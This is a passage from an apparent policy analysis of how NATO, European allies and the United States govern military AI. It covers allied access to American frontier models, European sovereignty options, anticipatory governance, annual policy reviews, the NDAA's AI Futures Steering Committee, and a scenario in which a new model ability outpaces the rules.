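Britain was among the first countries to evaluate Mythos, but in late September the White House asked American companies to stop giving their models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for dangers. The official reason was that the developers are American, so the United States should test their models first, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites The Telegraph and Politico. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. By 11 October the White House had backed down, and the British government was preparing to call for international regulation of AI, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

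The British case shows how access to models affects testing. If the institute can't examine a model, it has no results to share, and smaller allies without such an institute lose a source of evidence independent of both the vendor and the US government.

NATO itself now uses frontier models for cyber defence. On 17 November, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it was working with NATO's communications agency to give the alliance's core institutions its advanced cybersecurity models. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reported that NATO operators had built and deployed AI agents with the company's help in an exercise that month. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) identifies the exercise as Crossed Swords, held in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November, and adds that cyber agencies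 in France, Germany and Poland also have access. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and all four now have published fixes.

The 300 billion tokens (text fragments) in that headline are a monthly peak. The figure includes both NATO's inputs to the models and their outputs, and an agent adds to the count each time it rereads the same program. ENISA's four repaired flaws are better evidence of usefulness, though on a much smaller scale.

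Europeans therefore have much better access than in July, but it is mainly for cyber defence and depends on decisions that a company or the White House can reverse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to version 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations. Even American companies have trouble with the White House's "trusted partner" programme for early access to the most advanced models, judging by The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

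### With or without American models

ICDS (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn, argues that European allies must be able to use AI in defence without the United States, "especially in the form of advanced models". It says these models would help coordinate strikes, cyber operations and other actions across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and that if Europe takes over more of its own defence, it can't leave this coordination to a country that may be absent. The brief calls for Europeans to deploy military AI faster and to build an entire AI industry of their own.

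ECFR gives examples of the risks of depending on the United States. Britain and France gave Ukraine cruise missiles, but Ukraine at first could not fire them at targets inside Russia because the mission-planning software and data fell under American export rules. Washington also temporarily suspended intelligence and military aid to Ukraine in March 2025. The Mythos restrictions are a milder case of the same problem.

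One argument for using American models is that they are more capable. An ally that chose a weaker model for cyber defence would leave open flaws that an enemy with a stronger one could find. ECFR favours more independence but calls America's technological lead "undeniable". Shared models would also reduce some of the disagreements between staff assistants. The American and European defence industries are already becoming more closely linked, and the German Marshall Fund (2026) cites nearly $9 billion of investment in European defence technology companies in 2025 as an example of new transatlantic links.

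A ministry can sign contracts with several vendors to protect itself if one restricts or withdraws its models. That does little against an export control, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all subject to US law. The June order covered only Anthropic's models, but a later one could cover all three companies. Under such an order, even an ally with a copy of a model on its own computers would stop getting updates.

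ECFR's remedy is open software whose source code every participating government could read. An independent multinational body would certify and distribute it, much as the Linux Foundation looks after the core of the Linux operating system. The proposal suits command software and drone controls, where an engineer can find a hidden restriction by reading the code. It works less well for a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of trained parameters that no one can read in that way. An ally that had the parameters could run and adapt the model without permission, but couldn't rule out a hidden flaw. The same problem applies to the strong open models from China, which a NATO headquarters would have other reasons to avoid.

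European militaries are more independent in narrow AI. The researcher Laura Bruun told Euronews (2026) that they have used AI in personnel work, logistics and maintenance for about ten years. Most of the newer European projects that the law firm CMS describes are also built for a specific task. IntSen2 analyses images from European satellites, a task similar to the ship detector's, and another project is building a swarm of ten drones. AIDA, which develops agents for cyber defence, is the closest to a frontier use.

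Mistral, the main European supplier of general-purpose models, has an agreement with the French armed forces and also works outside defence. In September, the European Space Agency signed a letter of intent with the company that includes looking at how to run AI on European infrastructure (ESA, 2026). The two had already worked together on Orbit, a secure AI assistant for engineering.

No European ministry appears to have published what its language models cost or how they compare with American ones on military tasks. Training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the computing would take about 25 million chip-hours and cost about $50 million. The allies announced more than $50 billion in new procurement at Ankara, a thousand times as much.

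Running the model takes even less computing power. At the same efficiency, about 230 chips could handle 300 billion tokens a month, NATO's peak use of OpenAI's models. Chips are usually less efficient when generating text, so the real number might be several times higher, but it would still be small compared with the number in a commercial data centre.

These sums leave out most of the cost of a frontier model, namely the researchers, the failed experiments, the data, and repeating the work when a better model appears. A European model of that size might still be well behind the American ones. It could be good enough to summarise contracts or translate letters during an interruption like the one in June. Being behind is a more serious weakness when the task is to find software flaws before an enemy does.

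ECFR accepts that a parallel European architecture would be costly, and supports building one only if Washington refuses to share control. For its staff assistant, a ministry could more cheaply use an American model normally and keep a European one tested and ready. Staff would have to practise with the European model in ordinary exercises.

### Speed, responsible use and the six principles

ICDS links the question of access to a disagreement over policy. Europeans had assumed that American AI policy would stay within the principles NATO agreed in 2021, and that weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with them. ICDS argues that the second Trump administration has since "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy to compete with China. Hegseth's strategy and NSPM-11 prioritize speed, while Europeans ask how to integrate AI safely, transparently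 and accountably.

The contrast is real but slightly oversimplified. NATO itself calls for generative AI "as soon as possible", and Horowitz found more continuity than change between Biden's and Trump's security directives. ICDS also describes European adoption as uneven. Some slower countries may be cautious on principle, while others may lack money, computing power or staff.

GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* notes that NATO's first aim is interoperability, while the EU gives priority to sovereignty and control over critical technologies. It identifies "unmanaged decoupling", in which the two develop incompatible military AI, as the main risk for Europe. A defence ministry in one of the 23 countries that belong to both could receive a NATO request to connect to an American system and an EU grant to replace that system.

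The six principles remain in force, and the United States does not appear to have withdrawn from them. The split affects how an ally can show that it follows them. For example, if a European navy buys an American ship detector that meets the four requirements in NSPM-11, it has to ask for evidence on explainability and unintended bias itself, because the requirements cover neither. The navy can require that evidence in the contract and test the detector on its own images. If the seller refuses, the navy can probably find another seller.

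When the same navy buys a frontier staff assistant, it has few sellers to choose from and little bargaining power. It can test the assistant's reliability on the tasks it approves and use its own logs for traceability, but it probably can't get the training data. NATO could set a common minimum for such evidence through its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, and 32 customers would have more bargaining power than one. But NATO works by consensus, so Washington would have to agree to a certification standard that slowed the purchase of American models.

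## How the strategies plan for AI that does not yet exist

A certification standard covers the failures its writers thought of, but the next model may do things they had no reason to test. NATO's 2024 strategy addresses this problem in one sentence, which calls for *anticipatory governance*. This means using foresight, wide consultation and planned revision to prepare rules and institutions for a technology before anyone knows its effects.

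### Foresight, engagement and integration

The idea of anticipatory governance comes from research on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. The US government was funding this research through its National Nanotechnology Initiative. In *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008) based the idea on foresight, engagement and integration. David Guston, one of the four authors, later defined it in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible".

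Guston's condition is hard to meet because people tend to learn what they need to know about a technology only after it has become difficult to control, a problem scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. In 2022 the Pentagon could have written almost any rule for language models, since few of its staff used them, but it didn't know which rules it would need. By September 2026 it knew far more, but 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, and a rule ending access to the chatbot would have disrupted work in every command.

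Foresight means working out several plausible futures and what each would require. Engagement means involving the people whom the technology will affect, such as soldiers, military lawyers and civilians who live near a possible battlefield. Integration means that engineers consider those people's concerns in the laboratory, while they can still change the design.

A navy can do all of this for a ship detector because it orders the program for a known purpose. Integration is much harder for an AI staff assistant, since the engineers work for a vendor with mostly civilian customers and the headquarters first sees the result on release day. Foresight is also harder, because it has to cover tasks that nobody specified.

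The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to which most NATO countries belong, turned the idea into advice for governments in its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, which its ministers welcomed in April 2024. The framework's five elements are values, foresight, engagement, adaptable regulation and international cooperation. For adaptable regulation, the OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* suggests trials supervised by a regulator and non-binding tools such as principles and technical standards, which governments can usually change faster than laws. NATO's six principles are one such tool.

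OECD (2021) describes strategic foresight as exploring a range of possible futures and their implications for present policy. Forecasting estimates how likely a particular future is. A forecaster might give a 60% chance that language models will be able to run a brigade's supply by 2028, and that estimate can later be checked against what happened. A planner who gives the same event only a 10% chance may still need to decide what the ministry would do if it happened. Anticipatory governance builds foresight into policy analysis and decisions, so that officials act on it.

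A precautionary ban stops a technology until its supporters show that it is safe. Anticipatory governance lets the technology go ahead and relies on officials to notice trouble early and react. If those officials lack the power to change a rule, anticipatory governance protects people less than a ban would.

Some scholars complain that the literature describes anticipation only briefly and vaguely, but a small example shows what it could involve. Suppose a headquarters approves each use of its staff assistant separately, and planners test this rule against different versions of 2029:

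- Models have improved little, and the list of forty approved uses works well.
- Every monthly update brings abilities that nobody asked for. The list is always out of date, and the headquarters needs a permanent team to extend it.
- AI agents hand tasks to one another. Often no officer chooses the task, so a rule addressed to officers fails.

Without knowing which version will come true, the planners can decide now that agents may hand over only tasks on the approved list. This rule has little downside if such agents never become common.

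### Paragraph 16

NATO writes in paragraph 16 that "strategic foresight is needed" to promote its AI readiness. It gives anticipatory governance and alternative scenario planning as examples and wants both to be based on "participatory and responsible approaches". The wording may come partly from the OECD framework, which ministers had welcomed three months earlier.

The OECD treats foresight as an input to governance, which includes decisions. NATO instead lists governance as one kind of foresight, so a workshop could satisfy paragraph 16 even if no rule changed afterwards. NATO also doesn't say which body should do the work, what event should start it or when it should be finished.

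Outcome 5 of the strategy is a little more concrete. In it, NATO promises "360-degree monitoring" of trends in AI and data technology, including how adversaries may use AI. The monitoring is meant to deepen understanding of AI, but NATO does not link that understanding to a revision of its rules.

### The bodies that could act on it

NATO already has several bodies and programmes that could do the work. Its innovation page and its Alliance Digital Strategy describe most of them:

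| Body or programme | What goes in | What comes out | Power to change a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board | Views of members from government, universities, companies and civil society | Tools for applying the six principles, such as a certification standard | Yes, for NATO's own bodies, once it issues a standard; it can't change the principles |
| Digital Policy Committee | Foresight and measures of progress | Updates to the Alliance Digital Strategy, and reports to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body | Yes, for the digital strategy; a new AI strategy would probably need ministers or leaders |
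| Strategic Foresight Analysis | Scans of information technology, including cyber defence, with the help of an AI-based platform | Briefings, and a selection of promising products | No |
| 360-degree monitoring | Trends in AI and data technology | Better understanding | No |

The Review Board is the closest thing NATO has to what Guston calls engagement, because some of its members come from civil society. Secrecy limits that engagement, since these members can hardly discuss a classified targeting tool with the people it might affect.

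Strategic Foresight Analysis mainly helps the allies find digital products to buy. NATO describes its purpose as identifying products that could improve the alliance's capabilities, although it also wants the work to inform policy. An analyst who spots a powerful new model would therefore probably present it as an opportunity. The published description of the work doesn't include checking whether the six principles still make sense for such a model.

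NATO's Digital Policy Committee has the clearest instructions. The Alliance Digital Strategy tells it to monitor digital developments and to update that strategy "when warranted by significant changes in the strategic context", but sets no date and doesn't define "significant". This duty doesn't cover the AI strategy. The allies could extend it, since the same committee leads NATO's work on AI and oversees Strategic Foresight Analysis.

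### Annual reviews in the United States

The United States plans for future AI by scheduling regular policy reviews. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered an annual review of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and told agency heads to review their AI guidance every year as well. This schedule is much more frequent than before, as the current public version of the directive took effect more than ten years after the first.

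Even with an annual review, a new rule can come long after the ability it covers. If a new ability appears at a random point in the year, the next review starts six months later on average and twelve months later at worst. Trump allowed 90 days for the first update of the directive. If later updates take as long, the new rule arrives about nine months after the ability on average, and fifteen at worst. In nine months, a headquarters that installs a new model every month would install nine, while a navy that retrains its ship detector twice a year would retrain it once or twice.

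Reviews can also loosen a rule. A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks a rapid update of the directive posed to American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

Congress has made it harder for the Pentagon to change the directive without Congress knowing. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) list the duties Congress has imposed through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, notify them within 30 days of waiving it, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons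 it approves and deploys. Members of Congress may therefore learn of an update that the public hasn't seen.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress also created a Department of Defense steering committee to study *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. No such AI exists yet. DefenseScoop reported the plan in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) when House and Senate negotiators published their compromise bill in December 2025, and the bill became law on 18 December.

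*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), reproduced in full in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, requires the committee to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach AGI. The committee must study how the technology may develop, including frontier models, AI agents and chips modelled on the brain, and what adversaries may do with it. It must also examine how such systems would affect commanders and propose limits that keep people able to override the systems.

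The act doesn't define AGI, so the committee has to decide when a model comes close to it. What counts as advanced also changes as the technology improves. A model that would have been more advanced than any existing system when Congress passed the act may be an ordinary product by the time the committee reports.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the country's second-highest military officer co-chair the committee, and its members include the second-in-command of each service. These people can put the committee's ideas into practice, whereas NATO's foresight analysts can only advise. The committee is much weaker at engaging outsiders, because Congress reserved no seats for civil society or the companies that build frontier models, although the Secretary may add representatives of "innovation centers".

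The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and the committee must meet at least every three months. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Deputy Secretary must publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed or had met, but the act doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. They worry that it has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its busy members might delegate the work to subordinates who will satisfy Congress and postpone the difficult disagreements. But similar committees have spurred Pentagon action on software and autonomous systems, and pressure from Congress can help.

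*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), published by Senator Jim Banks' office, reproduces a letter of 3 March in which Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days. He wanted the committee to examine whether AI could become so good at AI research that its abilities grow very quickly, and whether this could give one country a lasting lead. He also asked which signs, such as power use, cooling or chip shipments, would reveal a secret Chinese project. A list of such signs would give the Pentagon a reason to act at a particular time, which paragraph 16 of NATO's strategy does not provide.

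The committee can formulate a policy, but the act doesn't oblige the Pentagon to adopt it. The committee continues for eleven months after its January report but isn't required to produce anything else. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress use hearings and briefings in that period to make sure the findings reach the rest of the department.

### How long revision has taken

One way to test these arrangements is to measure how long each institution took to deal with general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022:

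| Text | Months after ChatGPT, rounded | Treatment of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon memo creating Task Force Lima | 8 | Orders a study of generative AI |
| NATO's revised AI strategy | 19 | Distinguishes them from narrow AI, without separate rules |
| Biden's NSM-25 | 23 | Defines frontier models and sets up voluntary tests |
| Pentagon test manual | 24 | Excludes generative AI until test procedures mature |
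| Directive 3000.09 | 48 so far | No mention in the latest public version |

NATO was faster than the White House on this measure, but the starting date makes everyone look faster than they were. OpenAI opened GPT-3, a language model that could already translate, summarise and answer questions, to outside developers in June 2020. NATO appointed a group of 12 outside experts on new technologies the next month, but its first AI strategy, which came sixteen months after GPT-3, didn't single out such models. The revised strategy came about four years after GPT-3. Other institutions missed the change too, and the OECD's *Shaping technology development through anticipation and governance* notes that generative AI "took many by surprise".

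NATO may not have needed to revise its strategy faster. Its six principles apply to all AI, and the allies kept them when they revised the strategy. NATO has since bought Maven and started using OpenAI's cybersecurity models without another revision. Reopening the text could also leave the allies with weaker principles, because 32 governments would have to agree again and Washington now gives more weight to speed than it did in 2021.

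NATO's process may be too slow for this technology, but that can't fully explain why its public strategy doesn't mention AI agents, which its operators deployed in an exercise in November 2026. Since July 2024 the allies have agreed a rapid adoption plan, a digital strategy, a communications strategy and a package to increase defence production. They could probably have agreed a short update on AI if they had wanted one. The current text is nearly 29 months old, which isn't unusual for NATO, since almost 33 months passed between the first version and the second.

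The principles have held up better than the work of turning them into practical tools. Five years after ministers adopted the principles, the Review Board's certification standard does not appear to be public. A new strategy wouldn't help an officer decide what counts as a use case in a chat window unless the Board also finished that standard.

### A new ability that no rule covers

Imagine that a vendor releases a new version of the model behind a staff assistant on 1 March 2027. An American intelligence officer at a NATO headquarters discovers that it can recognise individual speakers in hours of intercepted radio traffic, and so follow an enemy commander from day to day. The previous version couldn't do this, and no approved use covers it. If the rules and deadlines stay as they are, they would require the following of NATO and the Pentagon:

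| Text | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's 2021 principles | A well-defined use case, with tests | None |
| NATO's 2024 strategy | Monitoring that might notice the new ability | None |
| Hegseth's AI strategy | A delivery schedule that enables the Pentagon to field the new version | 31 March 2027 |
| NSPM-11 | Reliable and controllable AI, with commanders accountable for lawful use | At once; agencies review their guidance yearly |
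| Directive 3000.09 | Nothing, unless the assistant is part of a weapon system | None |
| NDAA, section 1533 | A standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models | 1 June 2027, with assessments of major systems by 1 January 2028 |
| NDAA, section 1535 | A meeting of the Steering Committee, which could discuss the new ability | Within three months of the last meeting |

The deadline for putting the new version into service comes first. During March the officer would have general principles and an accountable commander, but probably no test results for this task. A careful commander would treat the identification as a lead and ask a linguist to listen to the recording, but a less careful one might add the speaker's location to a target list the same day.

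Section 1533 comes closest to what the case needs. It orders a Pentagon team to create a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models, and to match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the use. Basumallik and colleagues warn that its deadlines may be too long, since companies release new frontier models many times a year. If the vendor releases a version every month, the one the officer tried would be ten releases old by January 2028.

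The compulsory assessments also cover only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department. GenAI.mil easily meets that threshold, but a voice-tracking agent that serves thirty analysts in a special operations unit might not, even though its mistakes could kill people.

The navy has no comparable problem with its ship detector, because it plans each update and the new version still does the same job.

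Testing each new version of the staff assistant would close much of the gap between what the model can do and what the rules cover. The Pentagon's AI office could keep a list of 200 sensitive tasks that no approved use covers, try each version on them, and warn commands about any it can newly do. At half an hour a task, this would take 100 hours per version, or half a week for five people. The test would miss any ability not on the list, so officers would also need a quick way to report what they discover.
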